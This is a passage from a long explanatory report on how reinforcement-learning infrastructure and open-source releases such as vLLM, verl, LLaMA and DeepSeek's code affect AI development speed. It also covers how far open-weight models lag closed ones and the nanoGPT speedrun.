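Generating answers often takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) reports step times for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before engineers optimised its generation. Generation took 87% of each step, training 10% and the weight update 3%. Generation averaged 12,202 seconds (about 3.4 hours) and training about 23 minutes.

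The reason is that training processes all the tokens of a finished answer together, whereas in generation each token depends on the ones before it. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 10,000 passes through the model. In each pass, the GPU has to read the weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them. Engines therefore generate as many answers at once as GPU memory allows, using each reading of the weights for all of them.

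### How vLLM fits more answers into memory

A language model looks back at all the earlier tokens to choose the next one. The inference engine stores the intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the open inference engine vLLM to manage this cache better in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*. They calculate that a 13-billion-parameter model needs 800 kilobytes of cache per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens. An Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory has only about 12 gigabytes left for the cache.

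Earlier engines reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest answer a request might produce. At 2,048 tokens per request, the 12 gigabytes hold seven requests, even if most answers stop early. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in existing systems held real data.

Operating systems solved a similar problem decades ago with paging. Each program uses memory as if it were continuous, but the operating system stores the contents in small, scattered pages of equal size and keeps a table of their locations. vLLM does the same with blocks that hold 16 tokens each by default.

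Suppose a block holds four tokens and the question has seven. vLLM assigns two blocks from anywhere in memory, say numbers 7 and 1, which leaves one place free. The next stored token fills that place. For the one after, vLLM takes any free block, say number 3, and adds it to the table. Each answer wastes at most part of one block. With the default block size, if requests average 500 tokens, the 12 gigabytes hold about 30 requests instead of seven.

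Paging also suits reinforcement learning because the model generates many answers to the same question. The answers can share one stored copy of the question, and vLLM copies a shared block only when new tokens for one answer must be written to it. When Kwon and colleagues generated several answers per question, sharing saved 6–10% of the cache memory with short questions and 16–31% with longer conversations.

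vLLM combines paging with continuous batching, which earlier systems such as Orca already used. Under the old method a batch of answers started and finished together, so a 50-token answer kept its place until a 2,000-token answer was done. With continuous batching, the engine reviews the batch after every token, removes finished answers and starts new ones.

Kwon and colleagues tested vLLM on A100s in Google's cloud, with models of 13 to 175 billion parameters. On long conversations, it handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests per second as an idealised version of Orca that was given the length of every answer in advance, with similar response times. It handled 2.7 to 8 times as many as a version that always reserved memory for the maximum length. Orca's code wasn't public, so the researchers wrote both versions themselves. vLLM's advantage over Orca was much smaller on short requests to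 the largest model, where memory was plentiful.

Looking up blocks also made the attention calculation (the looking-back step) 20–26% slower than in Nvidia's FasterTransformer. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *vAttention*, later found that vLLM's attention code was up to 2.8 times slower than a leading version without paging. They also point out that engineers have to rewrite attention code to work with pages, so the fastest new versions may not support paging at first.

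### How verl divides the chips

An inference engine only generates the answers, so a developer needs other software to run the rest of the training loop. One open library for this is verl, which began at ByteDance. *HybridFlow* (2024) describes its design. Sheng, Wu and colleagues built it for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. This usually involves four models: the one being trained, the reward model that scores its answers, a critic that predicts the scores, and a fixed reference copy.

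verl places these models on GPUs using Ray, an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines, described in *Ray* (2017). One short program, called the controller, decides what runs and when, and Ray passes its instructions to the machines. The user groups GPUs into pools, so that models sharing a pool take turns and models in different pools can run at the same time.

verl can search for the fastest arrangement. For four 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, it gave 64 to the model in training, 32 to the critic and 16 to each of the others. On 16 to 64 GPUs, the fastest arrangement was for all the models to share all the GPUs.

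A researcher can also change the training method by editing the controller, without touching the code that runs on the GPUs. Sheng and colleagues write the standard method in eight lines and turn it into a safety-focused variant with five more. This probably shortens iteration time, but they didn't measure how long researchers took.

Generation and training work best with different splits of the model across GPUs. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, training spread each copy over eight GPUs, but generation took 60% less time with each copy on two GPUs than on eight. The GPUs therefore have to exchange pieces of the updated model before each round of generation. verl arranges the copies so that each GPU already holds some of the weights it needs and collects the rest from a small group of others. With 70-billion-parameter models, this made the switch from training to generation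 up to 78 seconds faster than in a rival library, OpenRLHF.

Sheng and colleagues report that verl processed 1.53 to 20.57 times as many tokens per second as three earlier systems, on up to 128 A100s. The top figure is from the comparison with Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner, which generated text without a key-value cache and so repeated a lot of work. For a 7-billion-parameter model on all 128 GPUs, verl was 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as OpenRLHF, the fastest of the three. Every answer in these tests had 1,024 tokens, so they didn't measure the time lost to waiting when answers differ in length.

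### Generating and training at the same time

That waiting became a serious problem with reasoning models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens for one question and far fewer for another. If every answer must come from the latest weights, GPUs that finish early sit idle until the longest answer ends and training produces new weights.

Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this by running generation and training continuously on separate GPUs. AReaL, which Fu and colleagues built at Tsinghua University, Ant Group and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses three-quarters of its GPUs for generation. When new weights arrive, it interrupts unfinished answers, loads the weights, recalculates the cache and continues generating.

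The drawback is that the model then learns from answers its older versions wrote, which can make training less effective. AReaL limits how many versions old these answers can be. The standard training formula keeps each update close to the version that wrote the answer, so Fu and colleagues changed it to keep the update close to a recent version.

On a mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% after training only on fresh answers. With answers up to four versions old, it scored 23.3% under the standard formula and 42.2% under the new one. With no age limit, the new formula's score fell to 36.9%. Each score comes from a single training run, and the standard formula did better at eight versions (35.7%) than at four, so the exact figures are noisy.

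The table compares training times on Nvidia H800 GPUs. Fu and colleagues estimated the verl times from its measured speed.

| Model size | GPUs | verl | AReaL | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 33.6 hours | 14.8 hours | 2.3 |
| 7 billion | 192 | 52.1 hours | 25.4 hours | 2.1 |
| 14 billion | 256 | 44.4 hours | 21.9 hours | 2.0 |
| 32 billion | 384 | 46.4 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.5 |

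Training the 7-billion-parameter model would take 1.1 days instead of 2.2. A team that ran five such jobs one after another would save about five and a half days, nearly 3% of the hypothetical 200-day cycle. Doubling the speed of a four-week run like Beam's would save two weeks, but only if the developer's software wasn't already asynchronous.

Fu and colleagues report a speed-up of "up to 2.77×". That figure is for the smallest model and compares AReaL with its own synchronous mode, which was slower than verl. The table's figures are a better guide and suggest that the gain may shrink as models grow.

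Other developers have adopted the same approach. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes slime, an open framework from the Chinese company Z.ai that uses Ray to run generation and training on the same GPUs or on different ones. Z.ai chose the asynchronous mode for agent tasks, in which the model works with tools over many turns. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes prime-rl, a framework from the company Prime Intellect that updates the model's weights while it is still generating answers and discards any answer that spans too many versions of the weights. Neither report compares how long the same job takes with and without asynchronous training.

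More recent work tries to reduce the harm from old answers. The method in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) discards some of the stalest answers and keeps most of the time saved. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each engine finish its current small batch before it loads new weights, so no answer is generated with more than one version of the weights.

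### Getting new weights to the engine

A trillion-parameter model occupies about a terabyte or more, and every copy of the inference engine needs the new weights after each update. Moonshot open-sourced checkpoint-engine, its tool for distributing them. The tool loads the weights into GPU memory and broadcasts them to all the engines, and each engine copies the part it needs. These stages overlap where memory allows.

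Moonshot's tool takes about 20 seconds to update Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs, according to *Checkpoint Engine*, its page on PyPI, a public index of Python software. The update took 21.5 seconds in a test with vLLM on 256 GPUs, and *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026) gives 16 seconds for a newer version. In *TENT* (2026), outside engineers who ran the tool on 256 GPUs with their own data-transfer software also reported updates within tens of seconds.

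How much a faster weight update shortens training depends on how long each step takes. In the Kimi K2 measurements, the update took about seven minutes of a step lasting nearly four hours, so cutting it to 20 seconds would save less than 3%. Steps in Fu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run took about six minutes. If each update had paused that run for a minute, its 250 steps would have taken about four hours longer.

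Sending the data may take less time than preparing and loading it. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends 260 gigabytes to six vLLM engines after every step. The network transfer takes about 0.7 seconds for each receiving machine. Most of the time is spent gathering the pieces, converting them to the format vLLM uses, and loading them.

Transfers matter more when generation and training run in different clusters joined by a slower connection. *NeMo-DCR* calculates that an ordinary transfer of a trillion-parameter model between clusters would add 87.5 minutes to each synchronous step. Its compressed method would add 2.5 to 5 minutes, making the whole step 1.36 to 1.52 times as fast.

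Fast updates also allow frequent releases. In *Open source is powering the next generation of frontier AI* (Caruana, 2026), Mark Collier, head of the PyTorch Foundation, says the online-shopping company Shopify feeds its AI agent's wrong answers back into training, and "they're updating the model weights every single day". He says only open source makes this possible.

This claim is only about how often Shopify releases model updates, because the company adjusts a model it already has. Collier also leads an organisation that promotes PyTorch, and he gave no details of how much each update changes or improves the model.

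### Who uses these tools, and who writes their own

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), open-source tools commonly use Ray to pass work between the training software and an engine such as vLLM. Developers' technical reports are broadly consistent with this, though they mention vLLM more often than verl.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reused the most open-source software. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), it built its trainer on Nvidia's open library NeMo-RL, which already had the asynchronous loop it needed. vLLM generated the model's answers, Ray coordinated the work and Kubernetes scheduled it. Fu and colleagues note that the developers of two earlier open models, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, trained them with verl.

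Poolside, which develops coding models, built its in-house inference library on vLLM but uses its own trainer and weight-transfer system, according to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Prime Intellect wrote prime-rl around vLLM and PyTorch, and AReaL combines SGLang, another open inference engine, with Nvidia's training software. Z.ai wrote slime and used it again for its next model, as *GLM-5* (2026) reports.

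Developers seem to reuse the inference engine more often than any other part. It contains a lot of specialised GPU code and works much the same for every lab. The code that coordinates the loop is shorter (Sheng and colleagues wrote verl in about 12,000 lines of Python) and depends more on each developer's training methods. So open tools have probably saved these developers much of the work of writing an engine, but the developers still do a good part of the remaining work themselves.

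### When the two engines disagree

A less obvious drawback of reusing separate programs for generation and training is that they assign slightly different probabilities to the next token, even given identical weights and the same text.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the differences to GPU code, number precision and the order in which the programs add numbers. Order matters because computers round. If a computer keeps only two significant digits, adding 1.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 from left to right gives 1.0, because it rounds 1.04 down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.08, which rounds to 1.1. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that vLLM merges some matrix multiplications that common training code may do separately, so the two can round at different points.

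The training formula compares how likely a token is now with how likely it was when the model wrote it. If vLLM gave a token a probability of 0.200 and the trainer calculates 0.204 from the same weights, the formula shows a 2% change before any learning has happened. Small errors can also build up over long answers. If the trainer's probability for each of 10,000 tokens were 0.1% lower than vLLM's, its probability for the whole answer would be about 22,000 times lower. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, but the mismatch can still make training unstable or cause the model's performance to collapse.

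The standard safeguard, which limits how much each update can change the model, doesn't solve the mismatch between the trainer and the inference engine. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that the error comes from the software and exists before the model changes. Another problem, described in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), is that the weights that work best in the trainer may not work best in the engine that will serve users.

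Some fixes for this disagreement give less weight to the tokens on which the two programs differ, and others change the number format. Many developers use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits than the older FP16. Using FP16 in both programs substantially reduces the disagreement. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these fixes and others, including MiniMax's use of a more precise format in the model's final layer.

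Mixture-of-experts models need an extra fix because they use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, and a rounding difference can change which ones. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to record the choices made during generation and repeat them in training.

Poolside avoids part of the problem because its inference library reads the trainer's own definition of the model, which is an advantage of writing more of the software in-house. These papers measure the mismatch's effect on training quality but not the time engineers spent finding it, so the number of days other teams have lost to it is unknown.

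### Bugs that appear at scale

Some faults show up only with long answers or many machines. Senghaas and colleagues could train on answers of up to 48,000 tokens, but some tasks needed at least 64,000. PyTorch's method for splitting long text across GPUs was still experimental for their type of model, made the results less accurate, and halved the number of data batches they could process in parallel. They reached 72,000 tokens by moving some data to the machines' main memory instead, but had to avoid one version of that technique because it leaked memory.

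vLLM's own method for spreading work over several machines stopped getting faster as Prime Intellect added more of them. The team replaced it with an independent vLLM server on each machine, after which speed rose in proportion to the number of machines.

Scoring answers also caused trouble. To test the model's code safely, prime-rl ran it in thousands of isolated containers. Each command sent through the standard Kubernetes interface took up to 2.5 seconds, although the code itself needed only milliseconds. The bottleneck was again etcd, the database that had caused problems in OpenAI's clusters, because Kubernetes recorded every command there. Prime Intellect wrote a service that contacted the containers directly.

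In Fu and colleagues' tests, verl ran out of memory with a 32-billion-parameter model and 32,000-token contexts. *FlashNext-RL* reports that its vLLM engines ran out of memory during weight updates, because references to the incoming data stopped the software from freeing it. Moonshot had to patch vLLM before checkpoint-engine could update models stored in a compact 8-bit format.

The most critical account is *Open-source LLM training is a mess. Here is how it all works*, by an engineer at Baseten, a company that trains and runs models for customers. It describes training runs with TorchTitan, PyTorch's reference code for large models, that failed in ways that were hard to debug. In one, the gradients grew out of control after 1,000 steps. The engineer still prefers vLLM for reinforcement learning and considers it the most reliable engine to use without modification. But Baseten is now writing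 its own packages to depend less on open training libraries, so that its researchers don't have to wonder whether a bug is corrupting their results.

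## What others did after LLaMA and DeepSeek were released

When a company publishes a model's weights, other developers could save time by building on them, studying the methods behind them, or training their own models on the released model's answers. The two best-known releases are LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published on 20 January 2025.

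"Open source" is a loose description of both LLaMA and DeepSeek's models. Meta licensed the first LLaMA for research only, and about a week later somebody leaked the weights online. Meta allowed commercial use starting with Llama 2 in July 2023. DeepSeek let anyone use R1's weights, but Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, called its models open weights "at best" because the company kept the training data private.

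### Programmers' activity after LLaMA

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) tried to measure LLaMA's effect on research by comparing how active two groups of programmers were on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, over 21 weeks around the release.

To find people who worked on language models, Habibi took more than 108,000 papers from Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their software, and collected their titles and abstracts from the research archive arXiv. Two commercial language models labeled a separate sample of 20,000 papers by whether they concerned large language models. Habibi trained a smaller model on those labels to sort the main list. He then compared about 6,400 researchers outside Meta who had contributed code to the language-model papers with about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI. Other AI researchers would have made a poor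 comparison group because language models were changing their work too.

Habibi compared each person's weekly contributions, mostly code changes, with their own average before LLaMA's release. For example, going from five contributions a week to eight is a 60% increase. The estimated effect is the average change among language-model researchers minus the average change in the comparison group. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without LLaMA.

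The researchers were less active in the first week, which Habibi thinks they spent trying out the new model. Their activity then rose for several weeks and levelled off. The main estimate is a 120% rise relative to the comparison group, and Habibi's estimates range from 40% to 140% across different methods and periods.

That range is probably too high, because averaging percentages gives a lot of weight to people who had been contributing very little. If one researcher stays at 20 contributions a week and another goes from 0.5 to 2, their average increase is 150%, but their combined total rises only 7%, from 20.5 to 22. Habibi also analysed the raw counts. One calculation gave an extra 0.78 contributions a week for each researcher, and another gave 1.133, which appears to be a ratio and would mean a rise of about 13%. The two results are consistent if the researchers had been making about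 six contributions a week, which is plausible. The raw counts agree with the main result only on the direction of the change, though Habibi treats them as support for it.

The choice of researchers may also inflate the estimate. Habibi collected the list of papers in January 2024, so it probably includes papers from the months after LLaMA's release. Someone who wrote code for a paper in spring 2023 would then be in the group partly because they were busy that spring.

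The timing also makes the rise hard to attribute to LLaMA. ChatGPT had set off a boom in language-model research a few months earlier, and the researchers' activity was already rising moderately before LLaMA's release. OpenAI then released GPT-4 18 days after LLaMA. Habibi repeated the analysis with data that stopped before GPT-4 and still found a significant rise, though a smaller one. This check doesn't account for the boom, which would affect language-model researchers much more than programmers outside AI. Habibi acknowledges that causal claims are difficult here and that the data don't show who used LLaMA.

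Even a reliable estimate would only show that people wrote more code, not that anyone finished a model sooner. Specialised models that developers built from LLaMA's weights, without pretraining their own, provide more direct evidence. Habibi mentions two, MathCoder and WizardCoder, whose developers reported scores close to or slightly above GPT-4's on a mathematics test and a programming test respectively. Skipping pretraining saved 60 days in the invented 200-day cycle. But these models were competitive only in narrow areas, so their developers hadn't produced a general rival to GPT-4 in less time.

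Researchers now use open weights widely. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified 157,446 papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Of the 2026 papers that used only one family of models, 44% used a family with open weights. Half of those used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Llama's share of all single-family papers fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. These figures include papers that only tested a model, so they show how widely researchers use open weights but provide little evidence about whether open weights speed up development.

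### DeepSeek's infrastructure code

A month after R1, DeepSeek (2025) announced that it would publish five code repositories in a week, one a day from 24 February. It described them as building blocks of its own online service. They covered most of the specialised software that a large model needs:

- FlashMLA computes DeepSeek's variant of attention quickly on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. *DeepSeek-R1*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, describes it and DeepEP.
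- DeepEP moves data between GPUs for mixture-of-experts models, in both training and inference.
- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices in a compact 8-bit number format. DeepSeek says that its core is about 300 lines long and that it beats expert-tuned kernels at most matrix sizes.
- DualPipe overlaps computing with communication during training, and EPLB spreads the work of a mixture-of-experts model evenly across GPUs.
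- 3FS is a file system that lets many machines read training data at the full speed of their disks and network.

EPLB is the easiest of these to understand. A mixture-of-experts model has sub-networks, called experts, that run on different GPUs. If one expert is used more than the rest, its GPU falls behind and the other GPUs have to wait.

If four GPUs hold one expert each and 100 tokens are split 50, 30, 10 and 10 between them, the step lasts as long as one GPU takes to process 50 tokens. EPLB evens out the load by making extra copies of the busiest experts. The first expert then has two copies on separate GPUs, each processing 25 tokens. The second has two copies processing 15 tokens each, and each copy shares a GPU with one of the experts that receive 10 tokens. Every GPU now processes 25 tokens, so the step takes half as long. The two extra copies take up memory, and the gain is smaller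 when the load is more even to begin with.

Other projects adopted some of this code within months. In May 2025, about ten weeks after DeepSeek's announcement, the developers of the inference engine SGLang described running DeepSeek's model on 96 H100 GPUs with DeepEP, DeepGEMM and EPLB, at close to the speed DeepSeek had reported for its own service. Reusing this code was probably much faster than writing equivalent code from scratch, though they hadn't tried the alternative. By mid-2026, according to Good First Issue's *deepseek-ai repositories*, GitHub users had made 1,279 copies of DeepEP and 1,029 of DeepGEMM to modify or contribute to. Many such copies are never used, so these numbers are a crude sign of interest.

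The benefit also depends on how much a developer's model resembles DeepSeek's. FlashMLA only helps models that use the same kind of attention, and EPLB only helps mixture-of-experts models. Publishing code like this therefore encourages other developers to copy the model's design, since fast software already exists for it.

### Learning from another model's outputs

R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* says R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full reasoning before answering. Others could therefore learn from R1's reasoning as well as use the model, whereas OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning.

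Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. A developer sends the stronger model, or teacher, many thousands of questions, discards answers that a checker finds wrong, and trains a smaller model, or student, to reproduce the rest. In the original form, the student also learns the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token. If the teacher gave one token 60% and another 35%, the student learns that both were reasonable, but the finished text contains only one of them. A developer can compute all of these probabilities if the teacher's weights are open, but a company that sells access to a closed model usually provides only the text, perhaps with a few probabilities.

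DeepSeek released R1 along with six distilled models, which it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. Eight days later, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to recreate the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model published about three weeks after R1, was made by training the smallest distilled model further with reinforcement learning.

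These teams had working reasoning models within weeks because they began with existing model weights, reasoning examples or a published method. But their models were tiny compared with R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and reproducing a method at that size takes far more computing power. The dates are therefore much better evidence of how fast a small team can copy an idea than of how fast a rival could build a model of R1's size.

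Developers can also distill closed models, so open releases are harder to credit for the speed of the companies that follow. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of training its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and the suspicion remains unproven.

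Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, argues that Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude when it made its largest open model, but that this is "nothing close to the whole story". Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and Mowshowitz thinks its size explains many of its gains. If so, much of Moonshot's progress came from paying for more computing power, which neither open weights nor distillation would provide.

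### Code for Huawei's chips

In late 2026 DeepSeek published code for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips, which is a particular problem for Chinese developers. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another chip can take a lot of work, as with the PyTorch functions that failed or slowed down on Google's TPUs.

DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the inference engine behind its own services, on 20 October (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips. Over two hours of real traffic, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the first token of an answer took a median of 277 milliseconds, and each answer then came at about 138 tokens a second (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*,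 2026). Most of the input was already in DeepSeek's cache, so a company with less repetitive traffic would probably get slower responses.

Huawei's Ascend chips still lag. According to Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* (2026), DeepSeek reported that an unnamed rival chip took 205 milliseconds to produce the first token. At the same prices, an Ascend chip earned about 37% as much per hour as the rival. DeepSeek gave no purchase or electricity costs, so these figures don't show which chip is cheaper to use.

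*Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the analyst Liu Dingding as saying that small teams no longer have to start from scratch on low-level optimisation for Chinese chips. This is plausible, but Liu gave no estimate of the time saved, and in early December the code was too new for other teams to have measured it. Teams running a full online service will also have to add a separate caching system and load balancing themselves, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* (2026). Because DeepInfer only runs finished models, it could shorten the work before a release and perhaps help with reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't speed up pretraining.

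### Who gains from openness

Lambert (2026) argues in *How open model ecosystems compound* that open developers gain most from one another's releases. He builds open models and campaigns for more American ones, so he has an interest in the answer. His argument starts from the fact that most computing goes into research, not the final training run. He puts the research share at about 80%, citing Epoch AI and the Olmo 3 project.

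Suppose 20 ideas look promising and only five of them work. A lab would have to try all 20 to find those five, but if a rival has already published them, the lab can check those and skip the other 15. Lambert thinks Chinese labs save one another a lot of computing and engineering this way, because their reports describe their methods unusually thoroughly. Experiments took 70 days of the invented 200-day cycle, so skipping many of them would save more time than almost any improvement in cluster software. But Lambert doesn't say how many experiments any lab actually skipped, and a lab that runs its experiments in parallel would save more money than time.

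Closed labs can read the same reports, but Lambert thinks they usually benefit less because they are some months ahead and have probably already tried the ideas. This seems right on average, though a lab that is ahead overall can still learn about a particular problem, such as how to use a chip more efficiently. Lambert's claim is hard to test because closed labs rarely disclose which outside ideas they adopt.

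The savings Lambert describes come mostly from knowledge and less from reusing weights. He writes that the leading open labs don't build on a single shared base model because each wants to fit its model to its own hardware, data and software. He also worries that companies take open tools and keep their improvements private. He says there is no truly open recipe, for example, for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models.

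Some of the followers' speed may come from experience. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives as its simplest explanation for Z.ai's success that the company is very good at its work and has developed this line of models for longer than almost anyone else. Z.ai released its first GLM model in March 2021, nearly two years before LLaMA came out.

### How far behind are open models?

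If open releases help other developers, the best open models might be getting closer to the best closed ones. Several organisations estimate the gap between them by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's current score.

Epoch AI has estimated several times how far open models lag behind closed ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite its 2024 estimate of five to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, updated this estimate for models since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate for cybersecurity, dated 16 October 2026, which puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models.

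Two government bodies also test models. CAISI, the American one, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated the cybersecurity gap in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

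*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues | 2024 | several tasks | 5–22 months |
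| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general index | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | same index | 4 months |
| CAISI | 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general index | 3 months |

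Open models were clearly further behind in 2024 than they are now, but since late 2025 the gap has mostly been three to seven months, with no clear trend. Much of the variation comes from how the gap is measured. Developers can train towards public benchmarks, which inflates their models' scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

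The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by one day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

Even for a single pair of models, the size of the gap depends on the tests. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at its release, which means R1 had caught up with o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) scored the same two models on different benchmarks and found R1 still well behind. On their scores, open models caught up with o1-preview only when DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

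The gap partly reflects what companies choose to publish. In Habibi's data on 86 models, models were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to have open weights for every ten points by which they beat the best open model on a 100-point test. A company with a big lead has a reason to keep its model closed because it earns more by selling access. Alibaba, for instance, publishes most of its Qwen models but kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed. If companies keep their best models closed, the best open model will lag somewhat even if open and closed developers progress equally fast.

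### Faster followers and the speed of the frontier

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each starting when a closed lab jumps ahead, and calculate that in each new era open models have caught up in half the time it took in the previous one. In the latest, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But three eras are only three data points, and the result depends on which closed model they measure against. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to overtake it.

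If the trend is real, followers have become faster, but the frontier could still be moving at its old speed. Suppose the best closed model gains two points a month on some index while the open models' lag shrinks from twelve months to four. Open models end up 16 points higher than they would have been, which benefits everyone who uses them. But the closed frontier is still gaining two points a month, and once the lag settles at four months, so are the open models, because a developer that catches up by copying can't keep improving faster than the developer it copies.

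The gap can narrow because the frontier slows down. Cloutier and colleagues say this happened in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI made GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o cheaper and faster than GPT-4 but not much smarter, which gave open models time to catch up. The frontier can also speed up. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was about six months behind and remarked that "the months are denser now", since closed models improve more in each one. If so, followers have to improve faster just to stay six months behind.

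Open models appear to be improving faster than closed ones, according to Mozilla's figures. The length of the tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in roughly a year. They could only do so if their developers were making advances of their own, so whether they take the lead is a useful test of how much those developers depend on copying. Lambert expects the best closed models to keep making new kinds of tasks possible, and writes in Interconnects that this leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

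Competition might still make closed labs move faster. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average interval between releases from the leading closed labs fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Open rivals may have contributed, but so may competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, and labs can release models more often without developing each one faster.

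Closed labs can also respond to competition by releasing finished models sooner. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after training ended, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Raschka warns that labs may reach a score privately before the public sees it, so open models may be further behind than his figures suggest. He says Kimi K3 trailed by 95 days at its release, and adding a 114-day delay would more than double that gap. If a closed lab cuts its delay because a rival is close behind, it shortens its development cycle only by spending less time testing the finished model.

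## The nanoGPT speedrun: a public record of training time

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on a fixed machine as fast as possible. Training time in the contest is easier to measure than the gap between open and closed models, because estimates of that gap depend on the choice of tests. Keller Jordan started the speedrun in 2024 on GitHub, where anyone can read the code behind each record and build on it.

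### The rules

The task in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is to train a neural network to a loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's replication of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. His network had 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train on the same kind of machine.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts about 10.5 million tokens it never trained on. At a loss of 3.28, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 3.8%.

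Contestants may change the network, the training method and the code, but not the stream of text. The clock doesn't count preparation, so contestants also can't use certain PyTorch settings that save a few seconds of training but can take more than half an hour to prepare. Even without those settings, the first run needs about seven minutes of preparation, far longer than the training now takes.

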